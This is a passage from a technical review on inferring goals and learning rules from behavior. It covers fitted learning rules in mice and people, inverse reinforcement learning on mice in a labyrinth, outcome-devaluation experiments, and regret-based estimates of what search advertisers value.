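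Fitting the rule uses up a check, so the observer needs a fourth policy to test it. This matters little in larger problems, because every improvement after the first provides many checks and fitting uses only one or two. But if the observer allows any rule, every reward fits, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. The family of rules being fitted must also include the true one. For the policy-gradient learner with three options, the family fits the first three policies almost perfectly with $k$ at about 1.03, but the observer still ranks option 2 above option 3.

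Averaging over several rules is a more cautious approach. If an observer thinks soft improvement and the proportional update are equally likely, the average of their estimates, 0.85 and −0.54, is 0.15, which slightly favors option 1 but isn't supported by either rule. Keeping both estimates would be more useful, since an assistant that knows the sign is uncertain can wait or experiment before it acts. Further evidence can also resolve this uncertainty quickly. If the learner chooses option 1 in 58 of the next 100 rounds, the odds become about 25 to 1 in favor of the proportional rule, and the average moves to −0.49.

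Averaging over several learning rules works only if one of them is close to the truth, because otherwise the weight goes to whichever wrong rule fits best. There is some hope that a short list of rules could be enough, because in the assistive bandit, the assistant trained on the greedy learner also helped three of the other four learners, but not the Gittins learner. Chan and colleagues didn't train an assistant on a mixture of learners, which would have tested averaging more directly.

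### Learning to read behavior from examples

Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict the reward from an agent's behavior, without using a behavior model. They train it on many tasks in which they know both the reward and how an agent behaved. One part of the network summarizes a set of episodes, and another uses this summary to predict the reward in a given state. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average of all the rewards that could have led to the behavior, weighted by their probability. An agent that optimizes this average gets the highest expected return possible given the behavior.

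In the main tests, a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal or move an object to it. A score of 1 means the arm or object reached the goal, and 0 means it got no closer than at the start. The network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 episodes and 10,000 states labeled with their rewards.

In one set of episodes, the arm circled the wrong position. The network learned to correct for this, and agents trained on its rewards scored 0.93 on the reaching task, compared with 0.96 for agents trained on the true rewards. In another set, the arm only gestured toward the place where the object should go and never picked it up. Agents trained on the inferred rewards still scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true rewards. Standard imitation methods scored zero or less in both cases. But the method needs a lot of data. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled states in each, the score on the reaching task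 fell to 0.50.

The network also sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards in places that the labeled states didn't cover, and the new agents exploited these errors. This would be a problem with learners too, because an agent trained on the inferred reward may reach states that the learner never visited and the labels don't cover.

The theorem's most important condition here is that the behavior must come from the same source in training and in use. The observer no longer has to know the learning rule, but the training examples have to include learners that use it. If half of the examples came from soft learners and half from proportional ones, the network's output for the first reversal would again average the two interpretations.

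Schwarzer and colleagues tested agents with fixed kinds of bad behavior, not agents that were still improving. Their network also treats the episodes as an unordered set, so without a label for the order it couldn't distinguish a learner who moves from 80% to 70% from one who moves from 70% to 80%. Adding one should be easy, and a developer could generate training examples by running copies of an artificial learner on many known rewards. For people, the examples would have to come from experiments in which researchers set the payoffs, and the results would apply outside those experiments only if people learn the same way there.

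## Laboratory data: learning rules estimated from animals and people

The methods so far assume a learning rule and infer the reward. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the reward for each choice, so they more or less know the reward and can estimate the learning rule instead. These experiments are the main evidence about which learning rules an observer can reasonably assume for an animal or a person.

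### A mouse, a wheel and two weights

Much of this evidence comes from one task that the International Brain Laboratory, a group of neuroscientists, uses to train mice in a standard way. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, sometimes clearly and sometimes faintly. The mouse turns a wheel to report the side and gets a drink if it is correct.

Researchers usually describe the mouse's policy with a few weights. In the simplest version there are two, a bias $b$ and a stimulus weight $w$:

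$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+ws)}}$$

Here $s$ is the contrast of the pattern, positive when the pattern is on the right and negative when it is on the left. A mouse that knows nothing about the task has $w = 0$. With $b = 0$ and $w = 2$, it turns right 73% of the time when a pattern of 50% contrast appears on the right.

*Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments* (Roy, Bak and colleagues, 2021) presents PsyTrack, a method for tracking how the weights change during training. Because a single choice reveals very little about the weights, PsyTrack assumes that they drift by small random steps. It looks for the weights over time that best balance smoothness against fit to the choices, and it estimates separately how fast each weight changes between trials and between sessions. Roy and colleagues applied it to mice, rats and people. PsyTrack can show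 when an animal learned, but it doesn't identify the learning rule because it treats every change as random.

### Which rule fits the mice

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (2020), added a learning rule to this model. Each change in a weight is now the sum of a step that the rule predicts and some random noise. Their main candidate was REINFORCE, a standard rule that estimates the policy gradient from one trial at a time:

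$$\Delta w_k = \pm\,\alpha_k\,(r-\beta_k)\,(1-p)\,x_k$$

The sign is plus if the mouse turned right and minus if it turned left, and $p$ is the probability the mouse gave to its choice. The input $x_k$ is 1 for the bias and $s$ for the stimulus weight. The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an error. The learning rate is $\alpha_k$, and $\beta_k$ is a *baseline* subtracted from the reward, which is zero in the plain version of the rule.

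If the mouse above correctly turns right, then with a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, its bias rises by 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027 and its stimulus weight by half as much. If it had turned left, neither would have changed. The factor $1-p$ makes the step larger when the choice was less certain. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* found a similar pattern in mice, rats and humans, where the effect of outcomes on later choices depended on how strong the evidence had been.

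Ashwood and colleagues fitted several learning rules to 6,000 trials from each of 13 mice, as the mice went from chance to more than 70% correct. They compared the fits using a score that penalizes extra parameters. For most mice, separate learning rates for the two weights improved the fit considerably, and in the version with baselines the bias had the higher rate in every mouse. LOGEL assumes a single step size for all the parameters in an update, so an observer who used it would mistake the fast changes in bias for evidence about the reward.

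The baselines mattered too. Plain REINFORCE with one learning rate accounted for 30% of the change in the weights on average, and the version with baselines for 92%. But these percentages are easy to misread, because Ashwood and colleagues calculated the share of each step's squared length that lay along the line the rule predicted. Squaring removes the sign, so a step in the opposite direction would count as fully explained. With two weights, steps in random directions would score 50% on average. A simulated mouse that followed REINFORCE, with added noise, scored 53%. The rule was also used in estimating the weights, which pulls the estimates toward its predictions.

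The predicted steps, added up over thousands of trials, closely followed the whole path of the weights, which is a better reason to take the baselines seriously. Ashwood and colleagues found a similar result in 19 rats that learned to compare the loudness of two tones. Still, the best-fitting rule varied considerably from mouse to mouse.

### Why errors seem to be rewarding

Many of the fitted baselines were negative. With a baseline of −0.5, a correct choice counts as a reward of 1.5 and an error as 0.5. If the mouse in the example wrongly turns left, its bias now falls by 0.037 and its stimulus weight by 0.018, so it becomes slightly more likely to repeat the mistake.

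*Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* (Geadah and Pillow, 2025) reports negative baselines in a larger group of 31 mice, which trained for a median of 22 days and 12,708 trials. Geadah and Pillow fitted each mouse separately, with five weights for the bias, the contrast on each side, the previous choice and the previous correct side. Most mice learned one side faster than the other, but which side was faster varied between mice. All 31 eventually reached the standard for the next stage of training, so the results may not hold for mice that never learned the task.

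As a check that doesn't depend on the learning rule, Geadah and Pillow showed that mice were less accurate than usual on the trial after an error. But mice make more errors early in training and when they aren't paying attention. A trial that follows an error is more likely to fall in one of these periods, so accuracy would be lower on such trials even if the mice learned nothing from their errors.

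Mice with a negative baseline can still learn the task, because the baseline cancels when the updates are averaged over the choices the mouse might make. In the example, the bias rises by 0.020 per trial on average with either baseline, since the larger steps after correct choices make up for the harmful ones after errors. An observer who compares the mouse's policy before and after a large batch of trials would therefore hardly notice the baseline, but one who interprets single trials with the plain rule would conclude that the mouse finds an error a third as rewarding as a correct choice.

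Geadah and Pillow also compared policy gradients with a standard model in which the animal learns the value of each choice and acts on it. The policy gradient model fitted the mice's behaviour better. They show that the two models can produce the same kinds of policy, so the difference in fit must come from how the policies change. This supports Ramponi and colleagues' assumption that agents learn by following a gradient, but the comparison covers only one alternative model and a task where choices don't affect later trials.

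### Fitting a rule without choosing its formula

Mice may not follow any formula that researchers have thought of. In *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025) therefore kept the simple policy with two weights but replaced the learning rule with a neural network. After each trial, the network takes in the current weights, the stimulus, the choice and the reward, and outputs a change in the weights. Because they never observed the true weights, they trained the network to produce weights that make the animals' actual choices as probable as possible.

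In simulations, the network recovered the main features of REINFORCE, and did so best when the simulated learner started out preferring the wrong side. The error in the recovered steps was 0.013 for a learner whose stimulus weight started at −2, compared with 0.029 for one that started at +2. The weights are easiest to infer when choices are close to 50:50, and a learner that starts out wrong has to pass through this range as it learns.

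For real data, Liu and colleagues used 12 mice from the same task and tested each rule on mice it hadn't been fitted to. They also tried a version of the network with a memory, which lets earlier trials affect the size of a step. The last column converts their scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the mouse's actual choice, taking 10,000 trials per mouse:

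| Model | Log-likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, baseline not allowed below zero | −68,532 | 56.5% |
| REINFORCE | −60,576 | 60.4% |
| Small network that predicts choices directly | −60,564 | 60.4% |
| Network rule, current trial only | −60,360 | 60.5% |
| Network rule with memory | −59,892 | 60.7% |

The network with memory did best. The differences were tiny, but consistent enough across mice to be statistically significant. Allowing a negative baseline improved the score more than ten times as much as replacing the formula with the best network. REINFORCE with a free baseline predicts these mice nearly as well as anything else in the table. It may not be as good for inferring a reward, because small errors in the rule can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

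Results from the fitted networks match the earlier work on errors and on the two sides. The step after an error tended to make the mouse less accurate. The network with memory also made larger steps after a run of rewarded trials, and rewards from several trials earlier still affected the step size. A mixture of fast and slow learners could in principle produce the same pattern, since fast learners have more rewarded trials. Liu and colleagues simulated such a mixture and didn't consistently find the effect.

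Training the network takes a lot of data, so data from different mice had to be pooled. When half of a simulated group learned fast and half slowly, the method recovered an intermediate rule that none of the simulated animals followed. Networks trained from different random starting points also gave somewhat different rules with similar scores, though the main features of the rules stayed the same.

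Ji-An, Benna and Mattar introduced the kind of small network listed in the table. Theirs had only one to four units, which makes it easier to work out what the network has learned. Liu and colleagues used eight because smaller networks did worse on the mouse data. *Discovering symbolic cognitive models from human and animal behavior* (Castro and colleagues, 2025) instead uses large language models to propose mechanisms. Liu and colleagues point out that both kinds of research have mostly dealt with bandit tasks, in which the payoffs change but the animal already knows what to do. The mice had to learn the task itself, which is closer to Alice's situation with her board game.

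### Reward size and consistency enter as a product

Studies of people often use a value-learning model. After choosing option A and receiving a reward $R$, the person updates its value and then chooses between A and B:

$$Q_A \leftarrow Q_A + \alpha(R - Q_A), \qquad P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c(Q_A-Q_B)}}$$

The number $c$ is the *consistency* of the person's choices, or one divided by the temperature. Suppose both values start at zero, the learning rate is ½ and the person gets a reward from A. If the reward is worth 1 to them and their consistency is 3, the value of A rises to 0.5 and the log-odds of choosing A rise to 1.5. If the reward is worth 3 and their consistency is 1, the value rises to 1.5 and the log-odds are again 1.5. Every later step scales in the same way, so the choice probabilities are always the same in both cases, and the data determine only the product $cR$.

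In the rule for the mice, the learning rate instead multiplies the reward, as the step size does in LOGEL. Geadah and Pillow call the learning rate and the reward exchangeable.

A mouse that learns quickly looks just like one that is very thirsty, so an observer can't compare how much different individuals value a reward. The observer can still compare outcomes for one individual. For example, giving a mouse drinks of two sizes could show that it values the larger one 1.5 times as much.

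Comparisons over time are also difficult. Geadah and Pillow let the learning rate vary during training and found that it eventually rose in mice on the standard program, which introduces faint patterns gradually, but fell in mice that saw all the contrasts from the start. They suggest that animals adjust their learning to how uncertain or changeable the task seems, but acknowledge that a changing learning rate is equivalent to a changing perception of the reward.

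There is independent evidence that the way an animal learns can improve. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, mice chose between two water spouts, and the experimenters switched which was better every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice got better at following the switches. A learning rule estimated early in training may therefore be wrong later.

In value learning, timing may help to separate the two factors in the product, choice consistency and reward value. If consistency halves, the log-odds of a choice halve at once. If each new reward is worth half as much, the log-odds shrink over several trials as the old values fade. But timing can't separate the two if a mouse that is no longer thirsty immediately cares less about all the water it expects.

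### Repetition can look like unequal learning

Many studies have reported that people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a review of this work, claims that this asymmetry generally appears across contexts and species. The asymmetry would matter to an observer because someone who learned only from rewards would eventually value an option that gives a reward half the time as if it always did.

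But people also tend to repeat their choices whatever the outcome, and this can produce almost the same behavior. Suppose two people choose between A and B. Both start by valuing each option at ½, a reward is worth 1, and their learning rate is ½. One learns equally from rewards and failures but has a habit that grows each time they repeat a choice. The other has no habit and learns only from rewards. With suitable values for the strength of the habit and the consistency of each person, these are the probabilities that they choose A again:

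| Outcomes of choosing A so far | Equal learning plus habit | Learning only from rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 80% | 80% |
| No reward | 50% | 50% |
| Reward, reward | 89% | 89% |
| No reward, no reward | 50% | 50% |
| No reward, reward | 80% | 80% |
| Reward, no reward | 67% | 80% |

Each failure lowers the value of A for the first person by just enough to cancel the growing habit, but has no effect on the second person. The two differ only when a failure follows a reward, and an observer would need to see about 50 such failures before the difference reached two standard errors.

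Katahira showed in 2018 that when a model has no habit term, repeated choices will look like unequal learning. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, tested this in a web experiment. In one version, 143 participants saw only the outcome of the option they chose, and in another they also saw the outcome of the option they didn't choose. Fitting a model without repetition gave clear evidence of unequal learning in both versions. That evidence disappeared when the model included a habit that builds up over several choices, but not when it included only the most recent choice.

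Sugawara and Katahira also reanalyzed two earlier datasets with the combined model, which allows both unequal learning and a gradual habit, and still found the asymmetry in one of them. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, a 2023 paper on the same question, examines a series of experiments in which the fitted learning rates had consistently been higher for outcomes that confirmed a choice.

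The combined model isn't a complete solution either. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran fitted a model with a habit but equal learning to participants' data from ten experiments. They used the fitted model to simulate 1,001 datasets per participant, then fitted the combined model to these. The fits showed unequal learning in nearly every experiment, although the simulated data contained none.

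Part of the reason is that researchers usually fit such models with *priors*, assumptions that favor some parameter values over others. A common prior favors habits close to zero, which makes the estimated habit too weak, and the remaining repetition then shows up as unequal learning. The false effect shrank without the priors, but Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that removing it entirely would take an impractical number of trials, so they developed a test that compares the measured asymmetry with what repetition alone would produce. Some published findings failed the test, but others passed, and the asymmetry was still significant when they combined the studies. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, cite another meta-analysis that detected both habit and unequal learning in people. Unequal learning is therefore probably real, but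 an estimate from any one experiment may be too large.

The same problem may affect the negative baselines in mice. The rule multiplies each step by $r - \beta$, so a negative $\beta$ adds a fixed push toward whatever the mouse just chose, right or wrong, as a habit would. Liu and colleagues list repetition as one possible cause of the negative baseline, along with forgetting and a mismatch between the model and the animal. Geadah and Pillow's model included the previous choice, but in people, controlling for one previous choice was not enough.

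Habits may be especially important early in learning, when the mistakes that could inform an observer are most common. *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures* followed 11 mice and 152 people as they learned to tell sounds apart. It found that bias and repetition dominated in the mice at the start of training and then faded, but had little influence in the people throughout. A rule estimated from mice may therefore overestimate repetition in a person learning a similar task.

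### What the experimenter doesn't know about the payoff

Even in these experiments, the experimenter knows what the animal receives but not exactly how much the animal values it. The models of the mouse task give a correct choice a reward of 1 and an error a reward of 0. But *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning*, an analysis of 134 mice, reports that errors were followed by a burst of noise and a one-second wait. If mice dislike these, an error has negative value. This makes the negative baseline more puzzling, because a mouse that dislikes the noise should avoid the choice that caused it, so whatever makes the mice repeat their errors has to be stronger than that dislike.

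A drink is also presumably worth less to a mouse as it gets less thirsty. Geadah and Pillow's mice did about 580 trials a day, so a mouse that was right three-quarters of the time had more than 400 drinks a day, but the models set the reward to 1 for every drink. Because the models multiply reward by learning rate, a mouse that is getting less thirsty would appear to be learning more slowly.

Turning the wheel also takes effort, which may deter a tired mouse more than a fresh one. People in a web experiment may get bored and press the same button to finish sooner, which would appear as a habit in the model. Researchers can reduce these problems by keeping sessions short, or by measuring how willing an animal is to work for the same drink at different times of day. Otherwise they have to let the goal vary in the model, which makes the reward unknown again.

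## Laboratory data: goals that change while an animal is observed

A mouse that has just had a drink may head for home instead of water, although it still knows the way to both. Several methods track such changes by letting an animal's reward vary during the recording. Researchers have tried most of them on the same data, from mice that were also learning their way around a labyrinth, so a change in a mouse's knowledge could be mistaken for a change in its goals.

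### Ten thirsty mice in the dark

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze of tunnels and left the animal alone for seven hours. The maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. A port in one dead end gave a drop of water, then nothing for the next 90 seconds. Ten mice were thirsty and could drink only there. Another ten had water in the cage and got none in the maze.

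The shortest path from the entrance to the port takes six correct choices among three options each, so a mouse choosing at random would follow it about once in 729 tries. All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. Their rate of wrong turns then fell by almost two-thirds over about ten drinks, and late in the night about three-quarters of their trips from entrance to port had no wrong turns.

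Some of the learning was abrupt. After 1,380 seconds in the maze, one mouse suddenly began to drink five times as often. At 2,070 seconds, it began to take long direct routes to the port from distant parts of the maze five times as often, though its rate of drinking did not change then. At least half of the thirsty mice showed a similar jump in their use of long routes.

The thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, and the other mice spent 95%. But Rosenberg and colleagues count everything except a direct walk to the port or the exit as exploring. A mouse that is desperate for water but doesn't know the way would therefore count as exploring.

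### A few maps with changing weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, build the reward from a few *goal maps*. Each map $u_k$ gives a number to every place in the maze, and the reward at time $t$ is a weighted sum of the maps:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^K \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Suppose one map has a 1 at the water port and zeros elsewhere, and another has a 1 at the way home. With weights of 3 and 1, the mouse prefers water. If the weights change to 1 and 2, it prefers home. Only the weights vary over time, so two maps of 127 places over 20 seconds require 294 numbers, while a separate reward for every place and second would require 2,540.

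The weights also have to change slowly. As in PsyTrack, they drift by small random steps, drawn from a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, which adds a penalty of $(\alpha_{k,t}-\alpha_{k,t-1})^2/2\sigma^2$ to the fit. A change of 1 spread over ten equal steps incurs a tenth of the penalty of a single jump of 1. Ashwood and colleagues justify this by arguing that thirst, hunger and fatigue vary slowly compared with single decisions.

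At each moment, the modeled mouse follows the soft-optimal policy for its current reward and plans as if that reward would last forever. Fitting starts from random maps and weights. It adjusts the maps to make the observed choices more probable with the weights fixed, then adjusts the weights with the maps fixed, and repeats until neither changes much. Ashwood and colleagues chose the number of maps, the discount factor and $\sigma$ by how well the model predicted visits left out of the fit.

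The analysis used 200 visits to the maze by thirsty mice and 207 by mice with water in their cage, picked by an algorithm that looks for similar routes. All visits in a group share one set of weights, which changes with the number of seconds since the visit began. Two maps were enough for the thirsty mice, one with a high reward at the port and one with a high reward at home. The port was worth more at first, and home overtook it after about six seconds. The mice with water in their cage also had a home map, but their other map gave rewards in many parts of the maze and a very low one at home. This second map had a positive weight early in a visit, when these mice explored.

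Ashwood and colleagues attribute the thirsty mice's change to satiation and fatigue, but six seconds is very quick for either. Practiced mice could reach the port in as little as two seconds, so by then many had probably tried it and turned back. The port would then have been empty for 90 seconds, which the model cannot take into account because its state contains only the mouse's location, not whether it has just drunk. A mouse whose goal was always to drink and then go home could produce the same curves.

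The method predicted the left-out visits far better than two IRL methods with a fixed reward. This is good evidence against a fixed reward for each location, but the comparison did not include a fixed reward that also depended on recent drinks.

### Goals that switch

Other models replace the gradual mixture with a hidden state that labels the animal's current goal. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) gives each goal its own reward and assumes that the next goal depends only on the current one. For example, if a thirsty mouse has a 5% chance per step of becoming tired, its thirst lasts 20 steps on average.

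The observer has to infer the labels and the rewards together. Suppose a mouse turns toward the port, which a thirsty mouse would do 80% of the time and a tired one 10% of the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the mouse is thirsty is 89%. The algorithm computes such probabilities for every step, using the earlier and later steps as well. It then refits each reward, giving most weight to the steps that probably belong to it, and repeats the process.

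On left-out visits to the labyrinth, this model beat dynamic IRL for both groups of mice. When the model had two goals, the thirsty mice appeared first thirsty and then tired, and the others appeared first to explore and then to tire. Zhu and colleagues conclude that goals probably change in steps. But in their simulated grid, their method predicted better than dynamic IRL even when both had a single goal. Some of its advantage in the labyrinth may therefore come from how it solves for each reward, not from switching between goals.

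Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, present SWIRL, a model that adds two kinds of memory. The chance of switching goals depends on the mouse's location, and the reward depends on both its current and previous locations. They used 238 sequences of 500 steps from the thirsty mice, whereas the earlier studies used selected visits of about 20 steps. They compared the full model with a single-reward model and with versions that lacked one or both kinds of memory. Each kind of memory improved predictions of held-out sequences.

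SWIRL found three goals: water, home and exploring. In the exploring mode, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the water port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which is consistent with the port having just run out of water. Adding a fourth goal only split exploring into two similar reward maps.

The latest model in this line replaces these hand-built kinds of memory with a small neural network that estimates the current goal from the record so far. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) reports a log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out labyrinth data, against −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per decision, the new model typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL.

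That gain may be overstated. The network's input at each step includes the mouse's move at that step. If the scoring used the same input, the model could choose a goal that fits the move it was supposed to predict. The score also kept rising with more goals, from −0.87 for one to −0.52 for six, so it doesn't show how many goals the mice had. Sheng and colleagues settled on three goals partly because they could interpret those three.

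### Checks on the inferred rewards

To check inferred rewards, *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) compares the reward maps from several methods with an ideal map that has rewards placed by hand. Agreement with the ideal map shows that a method finds what researchers expected.

Dopamine recordings offer a more independent check. Ke and colleagues also applied SWIRL to mice in an empty arena whose dopamine levels had been recorded, and found five modes. The inferred rewards correlated with dopamine at 0.48 in one mode but only 0.04 in another. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 on the same kind of data. But many neuroscientists think dopamine also signals the difference between expected and actual reward, which drives learning, so the correlation can't show that a change in behavior came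 from a new goal.

The modes that took over late in the arena recordings rewarded pausing. Ke and colleagues interpret this as the mice gradually disengaging, but a mouse that had learned the arena contained nothing of interest would also slow down.

### When learning looks like a new goal

All these models assume that the animal chooses good actions for its current reward, apart from some randomness, and already knows where each move leads. Learning can then look like a change in what the animal wants, as it can under the economists' assumption of rational expectations. A mouse that wants water equally badly all night will seem to get thirstier as it learns the way to the water port. If its real thirst falls as it drinks, the two effects could cancel, and the inferred reward would stay level.

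A switching model could similarly misclassify a sudden insight as a switch from exploring to seeking water. SWIRL's memory for location makes this error more likely. A mouse that knows the way to water from only some junctions would seem to want water only in the parts of the maze it knows.

The problem appears in Sheng and colleagues' own simulation, where each barrier an agent meets on the way to a goal raises its chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. They call the hidden count of barriers frustration. But an animal that gives up after hitting several barriers may instead have concluded that the way is blocked.

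Learning affects the studies to different degrees. Ashwood and colleagues selected similar visits, which left out roughly the first 25 by each thirsty mouse. They welcomed this because they weren't studying learning. Their clock also restarts with each visit, so learning over the whole night can't appear as a trend in the weights, though it could still blur the maps. SWIRL's 500-step sequences are more likely to be affected by learning. At the mice's average pace of about 2,000 decisions an hour, each sequence lasts a quarter of an hour, long enough for a mouse to have an insight.

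Ke and colleagues assume that the mice acted optimally because the animals had begun to take perfect routes to the port within the first hour, but this shows only that the mice knew one route. When a version of SWIRL with a memory of four locations predicted better than a version with a memory of two, Ke and colleagues suggested that a mouse "may not know the whole environment". That suggestion fits the data but weakens the assumption of optimal behavior.

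None of these studies fitted a model of learning to the labyrinth data, such as one that keeps the reward fixed and lets the mouse plan with only the corridors it has already visited. Without this comparison, a good fit is weak evidence that goals changed, because drifting rewards can fit any record. Limiting a changing-reward model to a few maps or goals makes it testable on held-out visits, but those visits came from the same mice on the same night, so a model that wrongly represents learning as a changing goal could predict them too.

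Zhu and colleagues did include a learning model in another experiment. Nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which worked, and the working spout changed after a mouse had mostly chosen correctly for a while. When set to three goals, their method labeled the mice as exploiting (86% correct), disengaged (64%) or exploring (56%). The probability of exploiting fell just after the working spout changed, then recovered.

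A mouse that wanted only water would also have to find the working spout again after each change. Zhu and colleagues plotted their scores relative to a standard value-learning model, but they conclude that several goals predict behavior better than one. Even if their model clearly outperformed the learning model, the result would be hard to interpret, because the state in their model includes the last three choices and outcomes. Under the exploiting goal, the mice mostly follow the win-stay, lose-shift rule, which is itself a way of learning.

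### Putting food in a familiar maze

An experimenter can separate knowledge from goals by changing one of them. In the classic experiment on *latent learning*, Tolman and Honzik (1930) ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day. Rats that always found food at the end made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found any improved only a little. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. The next day, these rats made about as few errors as those that had always found food.

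They could hardly have learned 14 turns from one meal, since the regularly fed rats had needed many days. They must have learned much of the layout while wandering, before they had a reason to use it. An observer who saw only the routes could not have distinguished this from a sudden burst of learning. The experimenters could, because they controlled when the food appeared and had the other groups for comparison. The rats did learn where the food was on day eleven, but they had already been hungry before then.

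Rosenberg and colleagues saw no sudden improvement in the mice that got no water, but point out that these mice may have a map of the maze that only a concrete task would reveal. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer, with modeling of mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth that suggests much of the learning takes place before the first reward.

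Such a test can use danger instead of food. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* describes mice that explored an arena freely and were later threatened. They tended to flee to their shelter by the shortest route, although they had never needed to escape there. They sometimes took a longer route, perhaps because they had learned the layout imperfectly or because being unpredictable helps against predators.

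Researchers can also teach the goal first and change the maze afterwards. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, eight mice learned in a small maze that a cue signaled a reward, then moved through a series of four larger mazes. In each, they took fewer unnecessary steps as they gained experience. They already knew what the cue meant, so they much more likely improved by learning the layout than by discovering a new goal.

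### Spoiling the food

*Outcome devaluation* changes the goal without changing the animal's knowledge. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made one of the foods unattractive by pairing it, away from the lever, with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again without delivering any food.

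Rats that had learned to dislike the lever's food pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, because pressing produced no food. They must have combined what they already knew about the lever with the food's new value. If food had kept coming, an observer could not have distinguished this from ordinary learning, in which each bad meal makes the next press a little less likely.

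The same test can also show when an animal is not acting for its current reward. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted. An observer who assumed the rats were acting well for their current reward would conclude that they still wanted the food. In this case, a less trained rat's behavior is better evidence of its current goal than a highly trained rat's.

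An experimenter could run a similar test in the labyrinth by letting a trained mouse drink its fill in the cage, shutting off the port and watching the mouse's next visit. If the mouse no longer ran to the port, its desire for water would have fallen while its knowledge of the maze stayed the same. If it still ran there out of habit, dynamic IRL and the switching models would wrongly infer that it was thirsty.

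## Field data: bidders, shoppers and clinicians who are still learning

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely make a learner thirsty or spoil its food, so they rely on records of choices and on what they already know about the payoffs. In online advertising they know a lot about the payoffs, because the auction rules determine what any other bid would have won.

### Inferring an advertiser's value from its regret

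A search engine auctions the advertising positions next to its results. Each advertiser bids an amount per click and pays only when someone clicks, and higher bids generally get better positions. In the usual *generalized second-price* auction, the price per click is the lowest bid that would have kept the position. A click is worth some amount $v$ to the advertiser, perhaps because one visitor in fifty buys something. The search engine sees the bids but not $v$.

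Economists had usually inferred $v$ by assuming that every advertiser already bids as well as possible against the others. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that the advertiser has low regret. If its average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then for every fixed alternative bid $b'$

$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta P(b')$ is the average number of extra clicks that $b'$ would have won against the same rivals, and $\Delta C(b')$ is the extra cost. If an alternative breaks this condition, the advertiser lost more than $\varepsilon$ by not using it.

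Suppose an advertiser kept changing its bid for a week, and we compare its results with those of two fixed bids:

| Bids | Clicks per hour | Cost per hour (dollars) | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser's actual bids | 10 | 6 | |
| Always the higher bid | 14 | 12 | $4v \le 6 + \varepsilon$ |
| Always the lower bid | 6 | 2 | $-4v \le -4 + \varepsilon$ |

If the advertiser has zero regret, a click must be worth between 1.00 and 1.50 dollars to it. If its regret may be as high as a dollar an hour, the range widens to 0.75 to 1.75 dollars. Each alternative bid rules out some pairs of click value $v$ and regret $\varepsilon$, and Nekipelov and colleagues call the remaining pairs the *rationalizable set*.

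Suppose the higher bid would have cost only 9 dollars an hour. The conditions become $4v \le 3 + \varepsilon$ and $4v \ge 4 - \varepsilon$, and no value of $v$ satisfies both unless $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.50. The advertiser therefore lost at least 50 cents an hour compared with the best fixed bid, whatever a click is worth to it. So the record is evidence of how well the advertiser bids as well as what it wants.

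The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply here because $v$ is the only unknown, and the observer can calculate the clicks and costs of bids the advertiser never made. In that result, the payoff of every option was a separate unknown, so low regret revealed nothing about the size of a preference. The method doesn't depend on exploration, since even an advertiser that never changes its bid reveals a range of possible values for $v$. It does need some alternative bids that would have won more clicks and others that would have won fewer. If an advertiser always holds the top position, a higher bid wins no extra clicks, so the record gives only a minimum for $v$.

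The calculation also assumes that the rivals would not have responded to the alternative bid, that the value of a click stayed the same all week, and that the advertiser cares only about clicks and cost.

### Search advertising on Bing

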